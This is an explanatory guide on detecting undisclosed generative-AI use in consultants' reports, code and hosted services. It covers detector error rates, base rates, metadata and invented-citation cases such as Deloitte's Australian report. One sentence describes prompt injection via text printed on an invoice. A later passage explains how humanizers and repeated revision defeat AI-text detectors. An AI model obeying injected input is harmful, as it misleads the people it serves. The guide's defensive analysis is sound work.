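# Detecting undisclosed use of generative AI in delivered documents, software and services

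## What a buyer can ask, and what evidence is available

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from a very large set of examples and produces new text, code or images on request. Vendors use these models to draft reports and write software, and also build them into products. Detecting undisclosed use means working out, from a delivered product and any records that come with it, whether the vendor used a model to produce it or built one into it without saying so.

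Suppose a city buys three things from one vendor: a 60-page report on how the city pays its suppliers, a repository of source code for a program that matches invoices to purchase orders, and an online service that reads scanned invoices and returns the supplier, date and amount. The city runs the matching program on its own servers, while the vendor hosts the invoice service. The contract requires the vendor to disclose any use of generative AI. The vendor has disclosed none, but someone at city hall doubts this. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) describes a similar concern at a real council, about a consultants' report that cost $435,000.

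Using a model is not in itself a defect. *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025), a guide for businesses from the Australian National AI Centre, discloses that it was produced with AI assistance and fully reviewed by the centre's staff. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, discloses that a model generated portions of the early drafts, and people checked the result.

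The city still has practical reasons to ask about AI use. Models can produce plausible references to works that do not exist, as Barolo notes in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so a generated report needs different checks from a human one. If a consultant pasted payment records into a chatbot, or if the invoice service forwards every scan to a model company, confidential data has gone to a firm the city has no contract with. The National AI Centre lists privacy and copyright among the legal duties that apply to businesses using AI for content, and the city will want to know what rights it holds in code it has paid for. It may also have paid for consultants' hours that nobody worked. There is a security concern too. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts prompt injection among the ways an AI system fails. In prompt injection, the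 model treats text in its input, here perhaps a line printed on an invoice, as an instruction.

### Three kinds of model use

Text or code is model-generated when a generative model wrote it and people rewrote little or none of it. It is model-assisted when people wrote it and a model edited or completed part of it. Software is model-dependent when it calls or contains a generative model as it runs, whoever wrote the software.

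The finding "there is AI in the code" is close to useless until someone specifies whether it means generation, assistance or dependence. Dependence is separate from the other two because it concerns how a deliverable works now, not how it was made. A programmer at the vendor could write the whole invoice service by hand, including the twenty lines that send each scan to a model company and wait for the answer. The service would still stop working if the model company closed the account. A model might, on the other hand, have written all of the matching program, and that program might be a plain comparison of invoice numbers and amounts that can run for ten years on a machine with no internet connection. The report cannot be model-dependent at all, because it is a document.

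The line between generated and assisted work is much less clear. Schnell describes one writer who asks a model only to correct the grammar, another who accepts a model's outline but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, has a model draft the text and then rewrites every paragraph. The ideas, structure and words can each have a different source, and a single label can't show these differences.

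Published scales divide AI use in different ways. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) has six levels. The lowest is fully human authorship, the next is autocomplete and small local suggestions, and the other four are forms of generation, from a simple prompt to a structured multi-step pipeline. The National AI Centre reserves "AI-assisted" for minor help such as spelling checks and puts substantial rewrites under "AI-enhanced", but it also uses "AI-generated content" as the umbrella term for everything a model has created or modified, even in part. According to the newsletter article *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, the European Commission tried to separate "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" in the first draft of a code on marking such content, then removed the distinction from the second. The city's clause, "any use", avoids having to draw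 a line, but a vendor who ran an AI grammar checker over the report would breach it.

People who build and test detection tools also have to decide what counts as AI use, and their definition may not suit the buyer. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, ran a trial of detectors for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that assumed AI text was wholly generated and ignored text a person had co-written with a model. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for scientific papers, reports that its two-way version cannot separate human text that a model has polished from generated text. Its developers therefore trained a three-way version on about 114,000 human texts, 114,000 generated ones and 71,000 polished ones. Each polished text was a human passage that a model had rewritten once for fluency and clarity, which goes well beyond a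 grammar check. An error rate from either project measures something close to what the city wants to know, but not exactly that. The document a buyer most often suspects is probably a report that consultants wrote together with a model, and a two-way test has no category for it.

### What the buyer can see

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigation of an AI system should start from what the investigator can reach, because access decides what anyone can collect and how firmly they can conclude. The same holds for a buyer. From least to most, the city might have:

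- The finished file alone, such as the 60 pages as plain text. The wording supports a judgement about generation and a weaker one about assistance. For a single file of source code, dependence may also be in plain view, if the file contains the call to a model.
- The file with its metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the content, such as author, creation date and editing software. A trustworthy record of how someone made the file can go a long way towards settling generation or assistance. Missing metadata settles nothing, since many ordinary ways of copying or exporting a file discard it.
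- The full repository, with every recorded change to the code. This level bears on all three questions. The history may name a coding tool as co-author, and the code lists the libraries it loads and the network addresses it contacts. There is one large gap: a program may contact only the vendor's own server, which then passes the request to a model out of the city's sight.
- Software running on the city's own machines. Staff can watch what it loads and where it connects, which is good evidence about dependence and almost none about who wrote it.
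- A live service that the city can query but not open. Its behaviour can point to a model behind it. Who wrote the service's code stays out of reach.
- The vendor's own systems: drafts, chat logs, server settings, bills from model companies. These can answer all three questions, as far as the records are complete, but the city gets in only by contractual right or by the vendor's consent.

The levels of access on this list are only loosely ranked. A buyer who moves from the repository to the live service gains evidence about what runs today but loses nearly all evidence of authorship. The city's access also differs by purchase. It has the file and its metadata for the report, and the repository and the running program for the matching software, but it can only query the invoice service.

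Dehghantanha and Homayoun have names for some of these positions. Black-box access covers only a system's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. Grey-box access adds logs, prompts and configuration, and white-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. The city has black-box access to the invoice service, and would have grey-box access if it could enter the vendor's systems. Vendors often cannot give white-box access, because a vendor that rents a model does not hold the weights. However, a server log of requests to a model company is enough to establish that the service depends on a model, without anyone examining the model itself.

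The useful evidence of AI generation or assistance is information about how people produced the work. For a report, this means drafts and work logs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for the equivalent information about how people developed and deployed an AI system.

Schnell points out that a detector can request nothing further from a finished report. With a live service, the city can choose each new test after seeing the last answer, which can only improve the best available test. It should keep dated transcripts because model companies update their models without notice, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn, and a result from March may not reproduce in May. The city can also question the report's authors. If they cannot explain why they chose a figure on page 40, that indicates how well they understand the report but does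 not establish how they wrote it.

### How a language model produces text

Several detection methods rely on how a large language model, the kind of generative model that writes text and code, produces a document. It works in tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words but sometimes parts of words or single characters. A typical model has a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

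*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In its example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the draw picks "all", the model computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", and so on. A 60-page report takes tens of thousands of draws.

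The probabilities come from raw scores. In a worked example in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the text so far is "The dog chased", and a toy vocabulary of three words gets the scores 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The probability of word i is

p(i) = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

where z_i is the word's score and τ is a setting called the temperature. At τ = 1 this gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "cat" to 0.86, and raising it to 2 brings "cat" down to 0.50. (The paper prints roughly 0.90 and 0.46 for these two cases, which do not follow from its own formula.) At a low temperature the output is more predictable, and at a high one it is more varied.

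Language models tend to choose predictable words, so many text detectors measure how probable each word of a document is under a language model. A watermark biases the model's random choice of words in a pattern that the model's operator can later test for. Because the choice is random, a tester can also send a live service the same question many times and study how the answers vary.

The probabilities themselves do not survive into the document. What comes out is ordinary text, and a person could have typed the same words.

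### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a program that scores text or code for the likelihood that a model generated it. In the detection task that NIST (2026) set for its current text challenge, scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 stands for total indecision. To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the detector flags an item. Take an invented trial on 200 reports of known origin, judged at two thresholds:

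| | Flagged at 0.5 | Passed at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.8 | Passed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 model-generated reports | 90 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 human-written reports | 10 | 90 | 2 | 98 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that the test wrongly flags, which is 10% at the lower threshold and 2% at the higher. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of model-made items that it misses, which rises from 10% to 30%. Both columns describe the same detector, and raising its threshold reduces false accusations but increases misses. The chance that a flagged report is generated depends on both rates and on how common generated reports are among those tested.

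ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate (one minus the FNR) against the FPR as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a random model-made item scores above a random human-made one. If three human reports score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three generated ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the generated report scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

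For a buyer with one report, a detection rate at a stated FPR is more useful than AUC, which averages over thresholds that nobody would use to accuse a vendor. The stated FPR has to be one the buyer would accept. Iyer and colleagues report detection at an FPR of 10%, so a city that checked twenty honest reports would expect to flag two. *SnapJudge* describes a three-way detector tuned at an FPR of 0.005%, or one human text in 20,000.

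Even an ideal detector makes some errors if humans and models can produce the same texts. Schnell considers a detector that knows exactly how likely a human and a model each are to produce any given text, when either is equally likely to be the source. Its average error is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no text could come from both sources. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. No program can do better with the same evidence, but different evidence can reduce the error, so the buyer's level of access matters a great deal. A longer text may separate the sources better, and a file's edit history or a chance to ask questions may help far more.

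A detector's flag also does not by itself establish a breach of contract. Schnell sets out the steps needed to get from one to the other for a student's essay, and they also apply to the city's report. The city would have to show that the text resembles model output, that a model generated it, that the person who used the model was on the vendor's staff (not a subcontractor, or a city employee whose briefing note the consultants copied), and that the disclosure clause covered that use. Each step needs its own evidence. A detector can contribute evidence for the first two; for the others, the city needs drafts, logs or the vendor's own account.

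## How much a positive or negative result proves

How much a flag on the city's report proves depends heavily on the base rate, the share of comparable reports that are model-generated. Suppose the city runs 200 consultants' reports through a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% FPR. If 20 of the reports are model-generated, the detector should flag, on average, 18 of them and 1.8 of the 180 human-written ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is then about 91%. If only 2 of the reports are model-generated, it should flag 1.8 of them and 1.98 of the 198 human-written ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

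| Base rate | FPR | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 10% | 4% | 18 | 7.2 | 71% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 48% |
| 1% | 4% | 1.8 | 7.92 | 19% |

With base rate π, detection rate d and FPR q, the calculation is

precision = dπ / (dπ + q(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is often easier to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, d/q, which is how many times more often the detector flags a generated report than a human one. Here the ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90, so odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, or 91% again. With an FPR of 4%, the ratio is only 22.5. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that try to predict rare violence, shows that at a 1% base rate a test needs a ratio of at least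 99 for half of its flags to be right. A ratio of 90 is slightly too low, as the table shows.

Two people at city hall can disagree about the base rate and still agree that a flag multiplies the odds by 90. But they need a base rate to work out how likely it is that a flagged report used AI, and published figures vary widely. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) report that the commercial detector GPTZero labelled as AI-written 29% of the 2025 essays submitted to an American master's programme that banned generative AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, but only about 6% of pages on .gov sites. At a base rate of 25%, the detector with a 1% FPR would have a precision of 97%. None of these figures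 is the rate for consultants' reports, so the city would do better to try a low figure and a high one and see whether its decision changes.

### What "no false positives" allows

So far the FPR has been treated as known, but in practice it is estimated from a finite test. A test can find no false positives even if the true rate is above zero. In a trial by Epoch AI, for example, two commercial detectors flagged none of 495 human passages. If the true rate is p, the chance of 495 clean results is (1 − p)^495, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.6%. In general, zero errors in n independent trials give a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the error rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. With a 90% detection rate and an FPR at that limit, the likelihood ratio in the Epoch AI example is about 150, which makes a positive result strong evidence but still far from proof.

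The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but the 495 passages came from 99 authors, five from each. In the extreme case, where all five of an author's passages always get the same verdict, the test contains only 99 independent observations. The upper limit then rises to 3%, and the likelihood ratio at that limit falls to 30. At a 10% base rate, this lowers precision from 94% to 77%. The right figure is probably between the two.

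The limit also applies only to text similar to the text tested. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on human academic writing and reported false positive rates from 0% to 100%.

### Several flags on one author's work

If the detector flags three reports by the same consultants, the odds should be multiplied by 90 three times, a factor of 729,000, only if false positives occur independently. Suppose instead that the 1% FPR comes entirely from one firm in a hundred, whose house style the detector always flags. The first flag still multiplies the odds by 90, but if the detector flags an honest firm once, it will flag that firm every time, so the second and third flags add nothing.

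There is some evidence for this kind of dependence. Park and colleagues found that the same professional edits, which changed a manuscript's wording but not its author or content, raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others. If a consultancy sent every report to the same editor, all of them would carry such an effect. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives on the web cluster within sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

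False positives clustered only mildly by applicant in a study of admissions essays. Isley and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram on essays from 2022 and counted its "mixed" verdicts as flags. It wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays, and 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay flagged. Applicants wrote about five essays each, so about 13% of them would have been flagged if the errors were independent, and 2.8% if the errors depended entirely on the applicant. I would hesitate to apply this result to consultants, whose reports often share a template and a copy-editor.

 

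Testing more documents also raises the chance of a false positive. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, a vendor that submits twenty honest reports has an 18% chance of having at least one flagged.

A flag from a second detector is worth much more when that detector makes different mistakes from the first. Schnell recounts a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 human essays by non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most, but they flagged 18. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors that work in different ways on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

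### Estimating a share without accusing anyone

The city may only want to know how common generated reports are. For that it need not reach a verdict on any single one. If a share π of the reports is model-generated, the expected flag rate is f = dπ + q(1 − π), and rearranging gives

π = (f − q) / (d − q)

or the flag rate minus the FPR, divided by the detection rate minus the FPR. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. If the detector flags 20 of the 200 reports, the estimate is (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 10%. Chance variation alone puts the plausible range at roughly 5% to 15%, even if both error rates are exactly right.

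Reports from the same vendor resemble one another, which widens the range further. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the estimator in a comparison of AI and human peer reviews, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers when it computes its uncertainty. The city could resample whole vendors. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied the formula to scientific preprints. They estimated the FPR on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumed the detector missed no LLM-generated papers, which makes their estimate too low if it missed any.

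The estimator is least helpful when flags are rare. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, studied whether stock analysts who use language models come to favour companies with high environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. To find the users, they ran Pangram on 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, and it flagged 105, or about 0.3%. It rated 29 of these fully AI-generated, 9 primarily AI-generated, 34 mixed, and 33 mostly human with some AI content. On this basis, Li and Yu counted 59 of their 811 analysts as AI users.

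An FPR of 0.32% would explain every one of those flags without a single analyst having used a model. Li and Yu chose Pangram because Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, had found it the only detector that could meet an FPR cap of 0.5%. But an FPR at the cap would produce about 163 false flags, more than the 105 observed, and the estimated share would come out below zero. (The usual practice is then to report zero.)

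Pangram's real false positive rate on analyst reports may be far below the cap. If it were one in 10,000, which is about what Visokay and colleagues measured for a newer version on old web pages, only three of the 105 flags would be false. So the flags could be nearly all correct or all wrong. Testing Pangram on a few thousand analyst reports from before 2022 would have largely settled the question, but Li and Yu don't describe such a test.

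Other patterns in the data don't show whether the flags are correct either. The 105 flags fell on 59 analysts, but if they had fallen at random on equally productive analysts, they would have reached nearly 100. This clustering would occur if some analysts had started using a model, or if some analysts' ordinary prose triggers the detector. About 70% of the flagged reports discuss ESG, against 35.5% of the others. Li and Yu attribute this to the models' influence, but it could also mean that Pangram misclassifies stock phrases about sustainability as AI-generated.

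Even without a base rate, we can limit the share of flags that are false: it cannot exceed the false positive rate (FPR) divided by the flag rate. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the 2025 admissions essays, and its FPR in the years before ChatGPT was at most 0.3%, so no more than about 1% of the flags should be false if that FPR still held. For the analyst reports, the 0.5% cap divided by the flag rate is more than 100%, so this check cannot rule out that every flag is false.

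### Measuring the false positive rate on the right text

Visokay and colleagues show that a detector's false-positive rate can depend heavily on the human text used to measure it. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Model-written text was still rare online before 2022, so they treated flags on pages from the 30 snapshots taken before then as false positives. They had set their main detector, a publicly downloadable version of Pangram, to flag 1% of the human text in a standard benchmark. On the pre-2022 pages, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language.

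Some of those pages could have contained early machine-generated text. To check, the team ran the stronger commercial version, Pangram 4, on a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 pages in the sample that the downloadable version had flagged, so the excess was almost certainly detector error.

The benchmark false positive rate was too low because the rate depends on the kind of human writing tested, and web pages contain templates and other features that the benchmark text did not represent. The rate varied even among English-only pages: it was 2.2% on .edu sites, 5.2% on .com sites and 5.9% on the longest pages. The team's second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable the wording is, had its lowest false positive rate on the longest pages (1.3%) and its highest on the shortest (6.9%). If the main detector catches 72%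 of generated text, as it did on one benchmark, its likelihood ratio is 72 at the advertised false positive rate, 16 on English-only pages and about 2.5 on bilingual ones.

A buyer should therefore measure the false positive rate on the vendor's own work from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Isley and colleagues did the equivalent with essays from earlier applicants to the same programme. They tried several definitions of a flag and kept the two that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average: GPTZero's "AI" label with high confidence, and Pangram's "AI" label, excluding its "mixed" label.

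For the city, this means asking the consultants for reports of the same kind from, say, 2019 to 2021, and running the old and new reports through the same version of the detector at the same threshold. The city should also extract the text from both sets in the same way, because leftover text can change the result. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay prompts and stray text from file conversion, 1,015 labels changed, 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

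A vendor may have only a few dozen suitable reports. If the detector flags none of sixty old reports, the upper limit on its FPR is 5%, which at a 90% detection rate guarantees a likelihood ratio of only 18. Sixty reports are still enough to reveal a house style that the detector flags one time in three. Old reports are a poorer guide if the firm has since changed its editor or template, and a firm founded in 2024 has none. Old reports by other consultants are then the best substitute.

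Recent work can't be used to measure a detector's false positive rate, however honest it looks, because some of it may well have been written with a model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged none of its sample of abstracts from 2013 to 2015. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Since the detectors flagged none of the older abstracts, model use is a more likely explanation for the newer figures than false positives.

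### Whether a negative result clears the vendor

If the detector passes the report, the likelihood ratio is (1 − d)/(1 − q), where d is the detection rate and q is the false positive rate. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the ratio is about 0.1, so a pass divides the odds that the report was AI-generated by about ten. If the base rate is 10%, the probability falls to 1.1%. If the city had started from even odds because it had other grounds for suspicion, the probability would fall to about 9%. In both cases the pass is good evidence in the consultants' favour, provided that the 90% detection rate applies to this report.

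The detection rate is much harder to check than the FPR. Old reports supply human text, but the city has no reports from these consultants that it knows are AI-generated. Isley and colleagues could not estimate a false negative rate for their applicants for the same reason. Visokay and colleagues had to use detection rates from labelled collections, where their main detector caught 66% to 100% of generated English text but only 36% in other languages. They excluded a collection related to the detector's training data, which would have raised the measured rate for fully generated English text from about 73% to 90%. With a detection rate of 36% and an FPR of 1%, a pass lowers the probability that a report is AI-generated only from 50% to 39%.

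A vendor who wants to hide model use can lower the detection rate further. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been through a humanizer, a tool that disguises generated text. At that rate, a pass lowers a 50% probability of model use only to about 49%. Humanizers do not always work, and Jabarian and Imas found Pangram robust to StealthGPT, the one they name. But a vendor can also run each draft through the buyer's detector and revise it until it passes. Every delivered report will then pass, whether or not a model wrote it.

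Checking a text with a second, related detector adds less evidence than it seems to. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the downloadable version had missed, compared with only 4% of those the downloadable version had caught.

A detector may flag nothing in a large batch of reports even when many are model-generated. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, points out that the share estimator breaks down when a test with a high false negative rate flags nothing. Suppose that 50 of the city's 200 reports are model-generated and so well disguised that the detector has only a 4% chance of catching each one. If its misses are independent, it will flag none of the 50 about one time in eight.

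## Traces that generation leaves in documents

Models and chat products sometimes leave direct traces in a file, which are things a human author would hardly ever produce, such as a citation of a nonexistent book or a fragment of a chat product's internal code in a web link. A detector's score is a statistical judgement about a whole passage, and consultants can answer it by saying that they write that way, but they will find a nonexistent book harder to explain. The false positive rate of a good direct trace is close to zero, so a single one can outweigh a low base rate. However, a direct trace is often evidence about only one step of the work, such as the search for sources.

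### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 the Australian employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cost AU$440,000. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He said he knew at once that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". A model hallucinates when it produces plausible but false information. Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the press.

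The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released the first press query, from 22 August, under freedom of information law. It listed two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, an apparently nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams, and a real article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. A second query, in another release by the department, was about a court case on welfare debts. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" (the judge is called Davies) from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. Rudge thought this was worse than the fake books because the report was in effect an audit of the department's legal compliance.

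Deloitte first said that a few titles did not fully match their sources, and it offered corrections the same day. Six footnotes had cited various pages of one invented book by Crawford, and Deloitte replaced all six with one chapter she wrote with two colleagues. It replaced Adams's article on social security with one about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Replacements like these make it doubtful that anyone had read the cited works before citing them.

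According to a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own chat tool, late in the work to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. Deloitte investigated and confirmed that the tools had introduced errors into the citations.

According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the methodology section of the revised report, published in October, disclosed a "tool chain" based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The department had agreed to that tool chain in advance, for analysing computer code, and hosted it on its own account. Deloitte's covering letter lists the tool chain among the additions to the methodology and does not mention the citation work. Rudge's inference from the fake book was correct, but the disclosure he called a confession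 concerned a different use of AI.

The department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, and asked for the final instalment back. Deloitte repaid the AU$97,587, about 22% of the price. In a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025), the firm's chief executive accepted that staff had not followed its review processes.

If Deloitte's account is complete, its report was model-assisted. The invented book was strong evidence that someone had used a model, but it did not show how many of the 237 pages a model had written. Department staff had checked the footnotes three days before the report's date. They listed broken links and missing page numbers but did not question whether the works existed.

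### Similar cases in Canada and in 2026

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 526-page health workforce report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost nearly $1.6 million. A local news outlet found that the report cited made-up papers, some of them credited to real researchers. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author with six others, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte Canada said that AI had supported a small number of citations and had not written the report. The fake papers are equally consistent with that account and with much heavier use of AI.

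A buyer can check a case study, which generative AI may have invented, by asking the organisation it describes. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others denied its claims about their use of AI. The company behind GPTZero attributed the errors to hallucination. *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (Irish Times, 2026) covers documents meant to win consulting work in the Middle East. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the firm had been accused of including as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

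### Chat markup and leftover phrases

Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS found that the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 cited seven studies that did not exist. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) reports that the White House soon replaced all seven, two of them with real studies by the same authors. The White House press secretary called the problems "formatting issues".

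Many of the report's links also contained the tag "oaicite", which ChatGPT uses to mark citations and which can survive copying and pasting. The BMJ called the tag a definitive indication that someone had used ChatGPT to gather the research. That seems right, since nobody would type such a string by accident, but the tag does not show who wrote the sentences around it. Officials deleted the tags on the day NOTUS published its story, according to the British newspaper The Independent. Because such tags can be deleted, a buyer should keep an untouched copy of every file as delivered.

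ChatGPT has also left strings such as "turn0search0" in copied text since February 2025, according to The Decoder. Links copied from it often end in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a parameter that websites use to track where their visitors come from. It shows that the link came from ChatGPT at some point, perhaps by way of a colleague's email. Web addresses in two footnotes of the Australian report run on into "digital.gov.au+10" and "dewr.gov.au+2", which look like the source labels that ChatGPT displays beside its answers. The department's reviewers marked one as a broken link and the other as accurate.

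Leftover chat phrases, such as "Certainly, here is a revised version" or a remark about the date of the model's training data, are strong evidence of AI use unless the document is quoting a chatbot. Stray asterisks and pound signs are weaker evidence because they come from Markdown, a formatting code that chatbots use but many programmers also type by hand. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that human text can contain any of the signs it lists. Searching a file for these phrases and symbols takes a few minutes.

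### File metadata and revision history

A Word file normally records its author, the last person to save it, the number of saves and the total editing time. Word also gives each editing session a random number and attaches it to the text added in that session. If 60 pages share one session number and the file records four minutes of editing time, somebody pasted them in. That person may have copied them from a chat window, but could just as well have moved a finished draft into the firm's template.

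The author field in a file's metadata sometimes contains the name of a program. Files built with the software library python-docx list "python-docx" as the author unless someone changes it. Chat products have used this library to make Word files for download, but ordinary reporting systems use it too. Such metadata is easy to edit, whereas tampering with a signed manifest is detectable.

An online document's version history is more informative because it can show whether paragraphs developed over several weeks, with false starts and corrections, or appeared all at once. A vendor can imitate gradual drafting by retyping generated text, so the history is most useful alongside notes and interviews. The marked-up copies that Deloitte sent with its revised report could show only changes made after delivery.

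### How to check a reference

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, gives a procedure for academic papers. A version for the city's report would be:

1. Take the references from the original Word file if possible. Text extracted from a PDF can lose spaces and join an identifier to the words after it.
2. Follow each link or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and compare the title it leads to with the cited one.
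3. If that fails, search for the title in scholarly indexes, library catalogues, court databases or the publisher's own site.
4. Compare authors, venue, year and page numbers with the record.
5. Label the reference as correct, real with a wrong detail, not found, or not checked. A failed search is not evidence that a work doesn't exist.
6. For anything not found, look for real works that it might be a garbled version of, and ask the supposed author or publisher.
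7. Open the work and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

The distinction in step 5 matters because people have always made mistakes in reference details. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checkers, compares the rules of three AI conferences. ICML counts a reference as hallucinated only if no document has a similar title, so a wrong venue or a few missing authors don't qualify. ICLR's account also covers "egregiously incorrect" details, and ACL gives no definition.

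İlter describes "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One had a real paper's identifier but an altered title and invented authors, so checking only that the identifier led to a real paper would not have exposed it. İlter's automated comparison of authors caught only two of nine chimeric references.

### How common invented references are, and how often checkers err

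*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers. Some real references always fail to match a database, so the study measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since before language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and social science. The paper also mentions invented citations in court filings but gives no rate for them.

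The share of papers with fabricated references is growing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences, most of them from 2025.

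Automated checks produce many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. İlter first reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. A recheck found that none of the 939 flagged citations was fabricated. The true fabrication rate was about 0.14%, or 13 references, all of which the first audit had missed.

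Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones, some with wrong details and others untraceable. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from the two counts.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
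| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

At these rates, if the city's report had 100 references and two were invented, RefChecker would probably flag both along with about 50 sound ones. Checking only the flagged references would halve the manual work, but a flag alone is very weak evidence that a reference is invented. HalRef, which is built for one conference's paper format, did no better than chance. Consultants also cite many government documents and web pages, which scholarly databases often lack.

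### Innocent explanations

Anyone might get a report number wrong in a reference. The Australian report cited an ombudsman's report as "No 3 of 2017" when it was No 2. The department's reviewers flagged the mistake in three footnotes but accepted the citation as accurate in two others. A person copying a citation may change a digit or drop an author, but is unlikely to produce a new title with a plausible journal, volume and page range.

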